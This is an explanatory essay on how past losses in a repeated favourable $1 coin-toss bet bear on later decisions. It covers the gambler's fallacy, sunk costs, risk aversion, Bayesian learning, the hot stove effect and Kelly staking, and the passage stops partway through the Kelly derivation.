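# Past Losses and Repeated Favourable Bets: Avoiding the Gambler's Fallacy and Sunk-Cost Reasoning

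## The repeated bet and the two mistakes

A favourable bet is a gamble that brings a gain on average, after subtracting the stake. Someone who takes the same favourable bet many times will still lose often, sometimes several times in a row. Whether those losses should affect the next decision is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Past losses can properly matter because they may be evidence that the odds are worse than the bettor believed, and because they leave less money to stake. People also let losses influence them when neither reason applies. Some commit the gambler's fallacy, believing that a win is more likely because none has come lately. Others fall into sunk-cost reasoning and carry on because of what they have already spent.

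### The $1 bet

A small game makes both mistakes easy to see. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, gave each participant $20 to play 20 rounds. In each round, the participant could keep a dollar or hand it to the experimenter, who then tossed a coin in plain view. The participant lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails.

The expected value of a bet is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a dollar handed over, that is

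½ × $0 + ½ × $2.50 = $1.25,

against the $1 that the player has by keeping it. The bet is therefore worth 25 cents a round on average, although no single round ever pays 25 cents: the player ends each one either $1 poorer or $1.50 richer. Over the whole game, someone who always bets finishes with $25 on average, and someone who never bets finishes with $20.

In this game, losing gives the player almost no legitimate reason to bet differently. The player knows the odds from the start and watches the coin fall, so a few losses reveal almost nothing new about them. The player's $20 also covers twenty stakes of $1, so even a player who loses every time can afford every round.

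The rounds are also independent, which means that no earlier result changes the probabilities of a later one. The chance of tails after six heads is one half, the same as on the first toss. Cards dealt from a pack and not returned are not independent. If the first card dealt is an ace, the chance that the next is a king rises from 4 in 52 to 4 in 51, so a player can learn something useful by keeping track of the cards.

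Expected value is measured in dollars, but a dollar may not matter equally to everyone. Decision theorists therefore average utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a person. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, gives an example from Daniel Bernoulli, written in 1738. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, so it is a favourable bet, and a rich man may sensibly buy it. A pauper should not buy it, because losing 9,000 ducats would ruin him, and the second ten thousand would improve his life much less than the first.

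The pauper is risk-averse. He values the gamble below its expected value because each further ducat adds less utility than the one before. A player could hardly turn down the $1 bet for the same reason, because the value of money scarcely changes over a range of a dollar or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If someone maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. Almost nobody is that cautious, so diminishing utility cannot explain why people refuse small favourable bets.

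Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, hold that a rational person may also give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, even if every dollar is worth the same to her. On that view, a player might be rational to decline the $1 bet. But she would have had the same reason to decline before the first toss, when she had lost nothing.

### Losing runs in a favourable game

A 25-cent edge on a $1 stake is large by the standards of most gambling, but the game still goes badly quite often. The chance that the first six tosses all come up heads is (½)⁶, or 1 in 64. If 64 people play, on average one will lose the first six bets and be down to $14.

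Losing runs that start later in the game are far more common, because they can start in many different rounds. Among players who bet in all 20 rounds, about 79% will lose at least three times in a row at some point, 48% will lose at least four in a row, and about 12% will lose six or more in a row.

A player who always bets stakes $20 in total and gets back $2.50 for each win. Eight wins return exactly $20, so the player ends below the starting balance with seven wins or fewer. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 137,980 contain seven wins or fewer, which is 13.2%; Shiv and colleagues give the figure as around 13%. Another 12% contain exactly eight. So about a quarter of players who make the better choice every time end with no gain, and roughly half of those would have ended with more money if they had never bet.

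### A win that is due, and money to get back

Suppose one of these players has lost the first six rounds. She has $14 and fourteen rounds to go. The next bet is the same one she faced at the start, where handing over the dollar returns $1.25 on average and keeping it leaves her with $1. If she takes all fourteen bets, she will finish with $17.50 on average. That is less than the $25 she could expect at the outset, since the six dollars are gone, but more than the $14 she has if she stops.

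She may instead decide to bet because she thinks a win is due after six heads. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that, in independent rounds, an outcome becomes more likely because it has been absent lately. It often starts from a true premise, here that twenty tosses produce ten tails on average. But to end with ten now, she would need tails on ten of the remaining fourteen tosses, or 71% of them, and the chance of tails on each toss is still 50%. Her best estimate for the whole game has dropped from ten wins to seven.

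The rarity of long streaks can also lead to the same belief. After six heads in a row, heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss, but a seventh head seems very unlikely because the probability of seven heads in a row is only 1 in 128. Six heads followed by a tail has the same probability, and those are the only two sequences still possible after the sixth head.

The belief is also called the Monte Carlo fallacy, after the casino where a roulette wheel came up black 26 times in a row on 18 August 1913. Fallacy Files' *The Gambler's Fallacy* recounts that players doubled and tripled their stakes on red during the run.

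Now suppose she avoids that mistake and knows that the chance of tails is one half, but she bets because she is six dollars down and wants to win them back. Those six dollars are a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. A win in round seven would bring her $2.50, the same amount it would bring a player who had never lost.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) defines the sunk-cost effect as people's greater tendency to continue with something once they have put money, effort or time into it. Its example is two friends who hold tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a radio contest and decides to stay at home, because the misery of the storm would outweigh the pleasure of the game. The other paid $12 for his and insists on going so as not to waste it. The $12 is gone whether or not he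 goes, and the two friends could agree on every fact about the evening ahead.

The friends differ in their reasons for acting, and the philosopher Ryan Doody turns this difference into a test in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. A person honours sunk costs if she chooses one option but would have chosen the other had she sunk nothing, with everything else the same. Doody chooses the neutral word "honours" because he denies that doing this is always irrational. The friend with the $12 ticket meets the condition if he would have stayed at home had the ticket been free.

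The player who is six dollars down is a harder case. The $1 bet is favourable, so she might well have taken it without the earlier losses, and then the test would not detect sunk-cost reasoning. Doody intends the test only as a sufficient condition, and allows that sunk costs may influence a decision without determining it. Here, the player's losses push her towards a bet that is favourable anyway.

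### How the mistakes come apart

The gambler's fallacy is a false belief about probabilities, while sunk-cost reasoning is a wrong reason for acting that even someone with accurate probabilities can have. To tell them apart, we can suppose that a friend who has lost nothing takes over the player's seat for round seven, with $14 of his own. If he watched the six heads and believes in wins that are due, he will be as eager to bet as she was. If her only reason for betting was to recover her six dollars, that reason does not apply to him.

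The mistakes also differ after good luck. A player who has won six times in a row and believes that results must even out will think a loss is due, and may sit out a round she should play. She has no losses to recover, so sunk-cost reasoning doesn't affect her choice.

The cleanest experimental evidence for the separation comes from Arkes and Hutzel (2000), *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*. They asked 148 undergraduates to imagine running an airline company that could build a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just begun selling a faster, more economical plane. Some students read that the company had already spent 90% of the project's money, and others read that it had spent nothing. Half of each group also read that a marketing department with a very accurate record put the plane's chance of financial success at 34%.

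Among students who saw that figure, 26 of 37 chose to finish the plane when the company had already sunk money into it, and only 11 of 38 chose to build it when the company had not. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success were almost identical, at 37% and 35%, so they cannot explain a gap of about forty percentage points in the choices. The money was imaginary, which is a reason for caution about the size of the effect, but the design does separate the influence of sunk money from that of beliefs about success.

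Outside such a design the two are harder to distinguish, because spending can also affect beliefs. When Arkes and Blumer told a similar story without stating a probability, people who had sunk money into the plane put its chance of success at 41% on average, against 34% for people who had not. This is a mistake about probability, but a different one from the gambler's fallacy. People had grown more hopeful because they had paid for the project, not because they thought the plane was due for a success after a series of failures. A second experiment by Arkes and Hutzel suggests that much of this hope arises after the decision to continue, as a justification for it.

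Even specialists use the names loosely. Fallacy Files quotes a 2008 United States Tax Court case about a lottery winner who spent most of his waking hours at slot machines. A psychologist testified that pathological gamblers take the "gambler's fallacy" to a delusional level, believing that if they play for long enough they will win back everything they have lost. The tax authority cited a Wikipedia definition to argue that the term meant something else, but the court sided with the psychologist. The belief she described combines two mistakes. Gamblers who want to win the money back are treating a sunk cost as a reason to play, and their confidence that they will succeed is a false forecast. Together these mistakes create a strong motive for loss chasing, which is betting more, or for longer, to recover losses.

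In the $1 game neither mistake does much harm, because both lead the player to take a bet she should take anyway. They would do harm if the prize were $1.50 instead of $2.50, because a $1 bet would then return only 75 cents on average and she should decline it. But a player who thinks tails is due, or who wants her six dollars back, would see as much reason to bet as before, because neither compares the price of the bet with its average return.

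In a favourable game, the opposite mistake is the expensive one. After six losses, the player may know that the odds have not changed and have no thought of winning her money back, but stop because losing hurts. The healthy volunteers in the experiment by Shiv and colleagues often behaved this way, taking the bet in only 40.5% of the rounds that followed a loss. The six dollars she has lost are no better a reason for leaving than for staying, though quitting can look like prudence, or even a wise refusal to throw good money after bad. If she sits out the last fourteen rounds, she gives up $3.50 on average.

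## Why a past loss gives no reason to stop or to go on

After six losses the player has $14. If she keeps her dollar in round seven, she still has $14. If she bets it, she will have $13 or $15.50 with equal chances, which is $14.25 on average. The six lost dollars are gone whichever she chooses, so they don't affect the comparison, and betting leaves her 25 cents better off on average.

The same holds for a loss of any size. If she began with W dollars, has lost L, and gains X on the next bet (X is negative if she loses), betting leaves her with W − L + X and keeping the dollar leaves her with W − L. The difference is X, whatever L is. Because the rounds are independent, X has the same probabilities after six heads as before the first toss, and its expected value is still 25 cents, as it will be in every later round.

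With diminishing utility the subtraction is less simple, but the loss still enters only through W − L, the money she has now. In *Sunk Costs*, Bass illustrates this with two couples, each halfway to a resort when they realise that they would enjoy the weekend more at home. One couple has paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit. The other paid no deposit but started with $100 less. The two couples now have the same money, preferences and prospects, so if one should turn back, so should the other. In the coin game, the friend who takes over the player's seat is like the second couple.

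Bass does not think that only present assets and future consequences can rationally count. If that were so, having made a promise would be no reason to keep it. This objection applies more strongly to unfinished projects than to a coin game, where the player owes nobody another bet.

### Getting back to $20

If the player bets in all fourteen remaining rounds, she will finish with $2.50 for each win. She needs eight wins to get back to $20, and the chance of eight or more is 39.5%, so if she plays on to recover her money, she will probably fail.

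She should still play on. Six wins would give her $15, which is more than she would have by stopping, and she has a 78.8% chance of winning at least six. Her average result from playing on is $17.50. She can no longer choose to have $20, so she should not judge her options by the chance of reaching it.

Judging a bet by its chance of recovering the loss can also make a bad gamble look good. Suppose someone offers to replace the fourteen rounds with a single bet of her whole $14, which returns $20 with probability 45% and nothing otherwise. It gives her a better chance of getting even than the coin does, but it is worth only $9 on average.

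### What the law of large numbers does not repay

A player has no reason to expect a long game to make up for the six losses. Her best forecast is that she will win half of the remaining rounds, which would leave her three wins short of half the total however long she plays. The law of large numbers implies only that her share of wins will almost certainly come close to one half if she plays for long enough.

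| Total rounds, starting with six losses | Expected wins | Shortfall from half | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 3 | 35% |
| 100 | 47 | 3 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 497 | 3 | 49.7% |

The share approaches one half because the same three wins become a smaller fraction of a growing total. In money, the shortfall is $7.50, which is the $6 she lost plus the $1.50 she could have expected to gain in those rounds. If she had enough money to play 1,000 rounds, she could expect a total gain of $250 at the outset and $242.50 after the six losses. She can expect the later bets to earn far more than she lost, but she could expect the same from them if she had lost nothing.

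Chance's *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler’s Fallacy* points out that the difference between the numbers of heads and tails tends to grow as the tossing goes on, even while their shares converge. With a fair coin, the average difference is about 8 after 100 tosses (8% of the tosses) and about 80 after 10,000 (0.8%).

### What the argument assumes

The player must know the odds, and the rounds must be independent. If she merely believed the coin was fair, six heads would be some evidence against it, and the expected value of the next bet might have fallen.

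Her stake must be fixed, and small compared with her wealth. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) criticises a decision theory textbook for advising readers to repeat any game with a positive expected value because their money is "bound to increase" eventually. The advice fails when each result multiplies the player's wealth. If she started with $20 and staked her whole balance on every toss at the same odds, she would have about $1,735 on average after twenty rounds, but only because she would have a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous fortune and would otherwise have nothing.

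A stake of $1 out of $14 is small enough for even a cautious player to accept the bet. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, cites Kenneth Arrow's proof that anyone who maximises expected utility, and whose utility changes smoothly with money, will accept a favourable bet if the stake is small enough. For example, a player who has no money outside the game and values every doubling of her wealth equally should accept the $1 bet whenever she has more than $3.

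Finally, she should go on only if no better use for the money has appeared. If another table opened where tails paid $3, she should move there, but that would be just as true if she had just won six times.

### Samuelson's colleague

So far we have assumed that the player would take the bet even if it were offered only once. Some people refuse a single favourable bet but want a long series of them, and they too appeal to the law of large numbers. If they are right, the number of rounds left could matter to someone deciding whether to go on.

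The best-known case comes from *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), in which the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead.

He was right about the probability. A hundred bets bring in $5,000 on average, and he would lose money only if he won fewer than 34 of them, a chance of about 1 in 2,300. But he could now lose as much as $10,000. Samuelson argued that someone who maximises expected utility must weigh every outcome, including the very bad and very unlikely ones, and not just the chance of a gain.

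Samuelson's theorem concerns a person who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could bring him to. Such a person, if he maximises expected utility, must refuse the series too. The proof is easiest to follow from the last bet backwards:

1. After 99 bets, the colleague is somewhere between $9,900 poorer and $19,800 richer than at the start.
2. At each of those levels he would refuse a single bet, so adding the hundredth lowers his expected utility whatever happened in the first 99.
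3. A series of 100 is therefore worse for him than a series of 99.
4. By the same reasoning 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none.

Samuelson's own informal version started from the first bet. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson reports Lara Buchak's objection that a person cannot judge the first bet without knowing which bets will follow. Starting from the last bet avoids this problem because no bets follow it.

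Stefánsson finds a different weakness in the step from "worse whatever happened in the first 99" to "worse overall". That step assumes event-wise dominance, the principle that if one option is better given each of several events, and one of those events must occur, then it is better overall. In Stefánsson's example, one of 100 tickets is drawn. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. A cautious person who knew that the ticket was among the first 34 might choose B, which would then be certain to pay. On any other ticket, both options pay nothing. Yet before the draw she might prefer A, since she will probably get nothing either way and A offers almost the same chance of a larger prize. Someone who thinks this pattern is rational has no reason to accept the principle, so Samuelson's proof does not apply to her.

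She also has to decide whether to treat the bet as a single choice. People face many gambles over a lifetime, and Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that a rational person should be guided by attitudes to whole courses of action. If so, Buchak's theory gives approximately the same advice as expected utility theory.

### When a series can be better than a single bet

Even within expected utility theory, the theorem depends on the colleague refusing the bet at every level of wealth in the range, as Samuelson said in a footnote. If the single bet became acceptable at higher levels of wealth, and the penalty for losses at lower levels was not infinite, a long series of bets might well be the best choice.

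For example, suppose that each dollar below the colleague's present wealth counts two and a half times as much to him as a dollar above it. One bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. With two bets, he gains $400 with probability ¼, gains $100 with probability ½, and loses $200 with probability ¼. The pair is worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so he accepts it. Adding the values of the two single bets would have given −50, but *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) explains that this sum is not valid in general because a person has to apply utility to the total result of the batch. The colleague also fails to meet Samuelson's condition, because he refuses a single bet at his present wealth but would accept another after either result of the first toss.

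Researchers have long disputed how often such cases arise. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid, 2002) describes two opposing effects of lengthening the series. A net loss becomes less likely, but the worst possible loss becomes larger. If utility falls slowly enough as losses mount, the lower probability of a loss outweighs its greater possible size, and the series eventually becomes acceptable.

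The economist Karl Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reached nearly the opposite result for a standard kind of utility, under which people become more willing to take a given gamble as they grow richer. In one of Whelan's cases the utility of having W dollars is −1/W. A bettor should then accept a single bet of $200 against $100 if

½ × 1/(W + 200) + ½ × 1/(W − 100) < 1/W,

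which is true when W is more than $400. In whole dollars, the bettor needs $401. To accept two bets together she needs $435, and to accept eleven she needs $1,103. Someone with $420 should therefore take one bet and refuse two.

These thresholds arise in large part because −1/W falls steeply as wealth approaches zero. A bettor with $1,103 who lost all eleven bets would have $3 left. The chance of that is only 1 in 2,048, but on this scale having $3 is more than 360 times as bad as having $1,103. Whelan considers only bettors who would have at least a dollar left after losing every bet, and all of them accept when there are thirteen or more bets. The disagreement with Ross comes largely from different assumptions about how bad the worst losses can be.

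None of this makes the colleague's original refusal look sensible. Whelan calculates how risk-averse the colleague would have to be if he had $10,001, just enough to survive a hundred losses. On the usual scale, where the utility function −1/W (W is wealth) scores 2, he would need a score above 8.5 to refuse the hundred bets and above 48 to refuse the single one. By Rabin's theorem about small bets, someone who refuses the single bet under Samuelson's assumptions must also refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000. Rabin and Whelan both think the colleague was more likely loss-averse, meaning that losses weighed more heavily with him than equal gains.

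### Committing to a batch and choosing each round

Samuelson's colleague wanted a contract for all hundred tosses, and another of Samuelson's footnotes specifies that the bettor cannot stop partway. In the $1 game, the player decides before each bet whether to play, and this can change what a series is worth.

Suppose someone with Whelan's utility of −1/W has $390. She should refuse a single bet to win $200 or lose $100, because she has less than $400, and she should also refuse a contract that binds her to two such bets. But if she can decide on the second bet after seeing the result of the first, she should accept the first. If she wins, she will have $590 and should bet again, and if she loses, she will have $290 and can stop. The right to stop lowers the wealth she needs for the first bet from $401 to $376, while a binding contract for both bets raises it to $435.

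Gollier (1996), in *Repeated Optional Gambles and Risk Aversion*, proved more generally that the option to take identical gambles later always increases willingness to gamble today. This gives the colleague a possible defence, though Whelan notes that it fits badly with what the colleague said. The colleague wanted a hundred bets so that the law of large numbers could work, and someone who stops early may never make a large number of bets.

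The bettor who starts with $390 and loses should stop because she has $290 left and the bet requires more than $400. A newcomer with $290 and no second bet to look forward to should also refuse it, so the past loss is not itself a reason to quit. Her stake was about a quarter of her wealth, so one loss was enough to change the right decision. In the $1 game, six losses still leave the player with fourteen times her stake.

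## When losses are evidence about the odds

So far the player has known that the coin is fair. Suppose instead that she can't examine it, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it is fair and a 10% chance that it lands tails only 30% of the time. The biased coin would return an average of 0.3 × $2.50 = 75 cents for each dollar bet, a loss of 25 cents. A fair coin gives her an average gain of 25 cents, so before the first toss her expected gain is 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 25 = 20 cents per dollar, and she should play. But each toss gives her evidence about which coin she has, and after enough losses she should stop.

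### Seven losses

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It starts from a prior, the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. After one loss, the player's probability that the coin is fair should be

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.52 = 86.5%.

The numerator is the chance that the coin is fair and she loses, and the denominator is her total chance of losing. Odds are quicker to work with for a run of losses. The odds that the coin is fair start at 9 to 1. A loss is 5/7 as likely with the fair coin as with the biased one, so each loss multiplies the odds by 5/7. Six losses reduce them to about 1.2 to 1.

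| Losses in a row | Chance that the coin is fair | Chance of tails on the next toss | Average gain from the next bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 48.0% | 20.0 cents |
| 2 | 82% | 46.4% | 16.1 cents |
| 4 | 70% | 44.0% | 10.0 cents |
| 6 | 54% | 40.9% | 2.2 cents |
| 7 | 46% | 39.2% | −2.0 cents |

After six losses the next bet is still barely favourable. The seventh loss makes it unfavourable.

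The number seven depends heavily on what she believed beforehand. If she had been 99% sure that the coin was fair, the bet would have become unfavourable only after fourteen straight losses. If she had been 90% sure but the suspect coin landed tails only 10% of the time, two losses would have been enough. She has good reason not to be completely certain about a stranger's coin, because then no number of losses could change her mind.

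She may not have two particular coins in mind. *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) models a player who treats her prior as a record of earlier results and adds each new result to it. With a record of five tails and five heads, three losses lower her estimate of the chance of tails to 5 in 13, or 38%, which is below the 40% she needs to break even. With a record of fifty of each, it would take twenty-five losses in a row to bring the estimate down to 40%.

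In all these cases a loss makes the next win look less likely, whereas the gambler's fallacy makes it look more likely. To know what a loss means, a bettor has to know how the game produces its results. In some games a failure does raise the chance of success, but the rounds in those games are not independent. If a player pays to open ten boxes one at a time, and one of them holds a prize, the chance that the next box holds it rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 after six empty ones. Some projects resemble the boxes more than the coin. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues (2007) that past spending on a project usually carries information about how much more it will need, except in the special case where the chance of finishing is the same at every stage.

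The amount of money lost on a bet doesn't affect how strong the loss is as evidence about the odds. A friend who watched the seven heads with no money at stake should now doubt the coin as much as she does. If she had bet $100 on one of the tosses, that toss would be no stronger as evidence than the others.

It also doesn't matter that the losses came in a row. If the coin is the same throughout, only the total wins and losses count, and with these two coins four wins almost exactly offset six losses. A player who won the first four rounds and lost the next six should still be 90% sure that the coin is fair. If she counts only the six losses, she will be 54% sure.

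### Paying to learn

After seven losses, the next bet costs her 2 cents on average, but it may still be worth making. The experimenter tosses the coin only when she pays, so if she stops betting, she also stops learning about the coin. Another toss might show that she was wrong to doubt it, in time for her to profit from the remaining rounds.

Suppose that three rounds are left and she plans to take the next bet, then go on only if she wins it. Her chance of winning is 39.2%. A win would raise her belief in the fair coin to 59%, and the last two rounds would then be worth 8.7 cents to her. The plan as a whole is worth

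−2.0 + 0.392 × 8.7 = 1.4 cents,

so she should take the bet. With only two rounds left she should not, because a win would then be followed by a single bet worth 4.4 cents, and 39.2% of that does not cover the 2 cents.

After seven losses in the twenty-round game, she has thirteen rounds left. Working backwards from the last round, as in the proof of Samuelson's theorem, shows that the right to play on is worth about 33 cents. After an eighth loss, the next bet loses 6 cents on average, but playing on is still worth 8 cents overall. After a ninth loss, she should stop. In a game of twenty rounds, learning about the odds therefore justifies two bets beyond the break-even point.

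Mathematicians call this an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone has to decide when to quit based on what she has seen so far. It is also a simple bandit problem. A person chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the ones she tries. The name comes from slot machines. *Cautious Exploitation*, which applies these models to organisations, describes a gambler who samples several machines to find the best one, when even the best often pays nothing.

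De Lara's player faces an endless series of such choices between a risky option and a safe one, and values later rewards less than earlier ones. The best strategy uses the Gittins index, which is roughly the sure payment per round that would be as attractive as trying the risky option with the right to give it up later. The player keeps trying the risky option while its index is higher than the safe option's payoff. The index is never lower than the risky option's estimated average payoff, because trying it also brings information. De Lara shows that a player who follows this strategy quits only just after a bad result and never returns, since nothing she sees while sitting out can change her estimate.

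*A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* shows that a more risk-averse person may be more willing to try the risky option, because what she learns reduces the risk she will face later. According to *Repeated Gambles, Learning, and Risk Aversion*, a very risky first choice can be optimal when gains and losses carry information about future prospects, even for some people with seemingly reasonable, cautious preferences.

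A player who really wants her money back might also say she is making one more bet to be sure of the odds. Learning about the odds is a reason to bet only if the result could change what she does next and she can't get the same information for less money. It is therefore not a reason to bet in the last round, or when someone else is playing with the same coin and she can watch for free.

### The hot stove effect

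A player who quits a good bet stops seeing its results, so they may never learn that it was good. Suppose 1,000 people share our player's beliefs, 900 of them have the fair coin and 100 the biased one, and all follow the best plan for the twenty-round game. About 58 will quit early. Of these, about 37 have the biased coin and are right to quit. The other 21 have left a favourable game after unusually bad luck, and will keep thinking it was probably unfavourable. Players who are too optimistic keep betting, so later results can still correct their beliefs.

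Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on any stove again, even a cold one. They argued that learning by repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. A person may then seem to dislike risk when she has only had bad early results.

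The bias can arise even if people respond to poor early results by sampling less instead of quitting. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) models a learner who tries something whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. She takes two trials, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. Her final estimate is the average of all her payoffs. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% are negative.

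Comparing a learner whose first two trials averaged +1 with one whose first two averaged −1 shows why. The lucky learner takes ten more trials, which dilute her good start, so her final estimate averages 2/12, or about +0.17. The unlucky learner takes only one more trial, so her final estimate averages −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad starts affect the final estimate more.

A learner who uses Bayes' rule gives less weight to a small sample, which removes part of the problem. Denrell proves that such learners' beliefs are correct on average, but that most of them end up too pessimistic if they take more trials after a good start. In his examples, when the true average payoff is as likely to be positive as negative, between 53% and 58% finish with a negative estimate. The pessimists are only slightly pessimistic because they have seen little, while the optimists are fewer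 and more confident. In *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, Le Mens and Denrell (2011) prove that systematic errors can arise even among people who process their information perfectly and understand how they came by it.

Experiments suggest that the hot stove effect influences real people, though it is hard to say how strongly. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points with probability 80% and otherwise nothing, an average of 3.2. The students were not told this, and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. They chose the better button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Fujikawa attributes the low figure partly to the hot stove effect, which works against a tendency to overlook rare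 bad outcomes. The individual results leave room for doubt, because eight students pressed the better button in less than 5% of rounds, but two of them never pressed it, so no bad result can have driven those two away.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is even harder to interpret. The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* cites Dittmar and Duchin (2016), who found that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. Those managers may have been avoiding risks that would have paid off, but they may also have learned something true about debt.

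One protection is to keep seeing results after leaving the table. Someone who watches the coin, or whose friends go on playing, can discover her mistake without risking more money. Another is to react more slowly to bad results, but Denrell and March point out that this also makes people more likely to persist with options that really are poor. In the computer simulations of *Cautious Exploitation*, updating beliefs slowly worked well when results were noisy, and updating somewhat faster worked better when payoffs changed over time. A player with a strong, well-founded prior already reacts slowly and doesn't need to slow down further.

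### "The odds are still good" and "the game has changed"

Once losses can be evidence, a player can find a plausible argument for whatever she wants to do. She can put her losses down to chance if she wants to win her money back, or to a bad coin if losing has upset her and she wants to leave. Either explanation may be true, and she can check by counting all the evidence by the same rule. The player with four wins and six losses should be 90% sure that the coin is fair. If she counts the wins as evidence but dismisses the losses as bad luck, she will be almost 99% sure. If she counts the losses but dismisses the wins as good luck, she will be 54% sure.

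People do not seem to do this every time money is involved. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2018) found no evidence that people give more weight to good news than to bad when only money is at stake. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) found a small effect in a setting closer to the player's, where two rival explanations could account for the same result. A computer chose one of two urns and drew a ball from it. There were two equally likely possibilities for the mix of colours in the urns, and participants estimated the chance that the ball came from the first urn. When that urn paid them more, their estimates rose by 1.7 percentage points on average.

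Most of the shift came from the roughly 17% of participants who seemed to pick whichever account best fitted the ball they had seen. Their estimates rose by 8.4 points, while those of the more than 60% whom Qiao classed as weighing both accounts rose by only half a point. None of these people was trying to recover a loss, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in someone who was. However, Qiao cites Engelmann and colleagues (2024), who found wishful thinking about possible losses but not possible gains, and more of it when the evidence was ambiguous.

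Choosing the explanation that best fits the results is especially risky when that explanation is that the game has changed. Suppose the player who won four rounds and then lost six decides that someone swapped the fair coin for the biased one after round four. The six losses are about 7.5 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one, since 0.7⁶ is about 7.5 times 0.5⁶. But she chose the moment of the swap after seeing the results. If, before playing, she would have put the chance of a swap right after round four at 1 in 1,000, the losses raise it only to about 1 in 130. She would need some independent reason to suspect a swap, such as having seen the experimenter reach into a pocket.

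She may learn far more from evidence of that kind than from another few rounds. She can ask to examine the coin, find out who supplied it and whether that person profits when she loses, or check that the prize is still $2.50. She can also look for results other than her own. If she learned after seven losses that the same coin had landed tails in 50 of its previous 100 tosses, the odds that it was fair would rise about six-thousandfold, and she should go back to betting. If it had landed tails in only 30 of them, she should leave at once, even if she had just won seven times in a row.

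## How losses change the amount to stake

A player who knows the odds learns nothing from six losses, but she has $6 less. This has hardly mattered so far, because the game fixed her stake at $1 and she had plenty of money left. If she can choose how much to bet, having less money usually means she should bet less, even though the bet is as good as before.

### Whose decision depends on wealth

A person with constant absolute risk aversion treats a gamble over given dollar amounts the same way however rich she is. Her utility from having W dollars is −e^(−aW), where the positive number a measures how cautious she is. If a bet changes her wealth by X, her utility becomes −e^(−aW) × e^(−aX). The first factor is the same whatever she chooses, so her wealth doesn't affect which bet she prefers. With a = 0.05, for example, she should stake about $3.24 at the odds of the $1 bet, whether she has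 $20 or $14.

Rabin's theorem about small bets implies that few people can be like this. Someone like this who refused the $1 bet would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $2.15 or gaining a billion dollars.

Wealth does matter under logarithmic utility, which values every doubling equally and makes the $1 bet worth taking only above $3. The threshold comes from the condition

½ log(W − 1) + ½ log(W + 1.5) > log W.

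This is the same as (W − 1)(W + 1.5) > W², which is true when W is more than 3. With exactly $3 she is indifferent, because a win would raise her wealth by half, to $4.50, a loss would cut it by a third, to $2, and these proportional changes cancel out. Starting from $20, she would have to lose seventeen rounds in a row to reach $3. Even then, W is everything she owns, so if she has $3 on the table and $500 in the bank, she should keep playing.

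### The Kelly fraction

Logarithmic utility also determines how much she should stake. John Kelly showed in 1956 that a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth also maximises its long-run growth rate, as Ziemba (2016) recounts in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*.

Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her bankroll on every bet. Let p be the probability of winning, q = 1 − p the probability of losing, and b the profit on each dollar staked if she wins. A win multiplies her bankroll by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets she will win a share close to p, so the logarithm of her bankroll will typically grow on each bet by

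g(f) = p log(1 + bf) + q log(1 − f).

Raising f increases the first term and reduces the second. Growth is fastest where the two effects balance:

pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f).

Multiplying out, and using p + q = 1, gives pb − q = bf, so

f = p − q/b.

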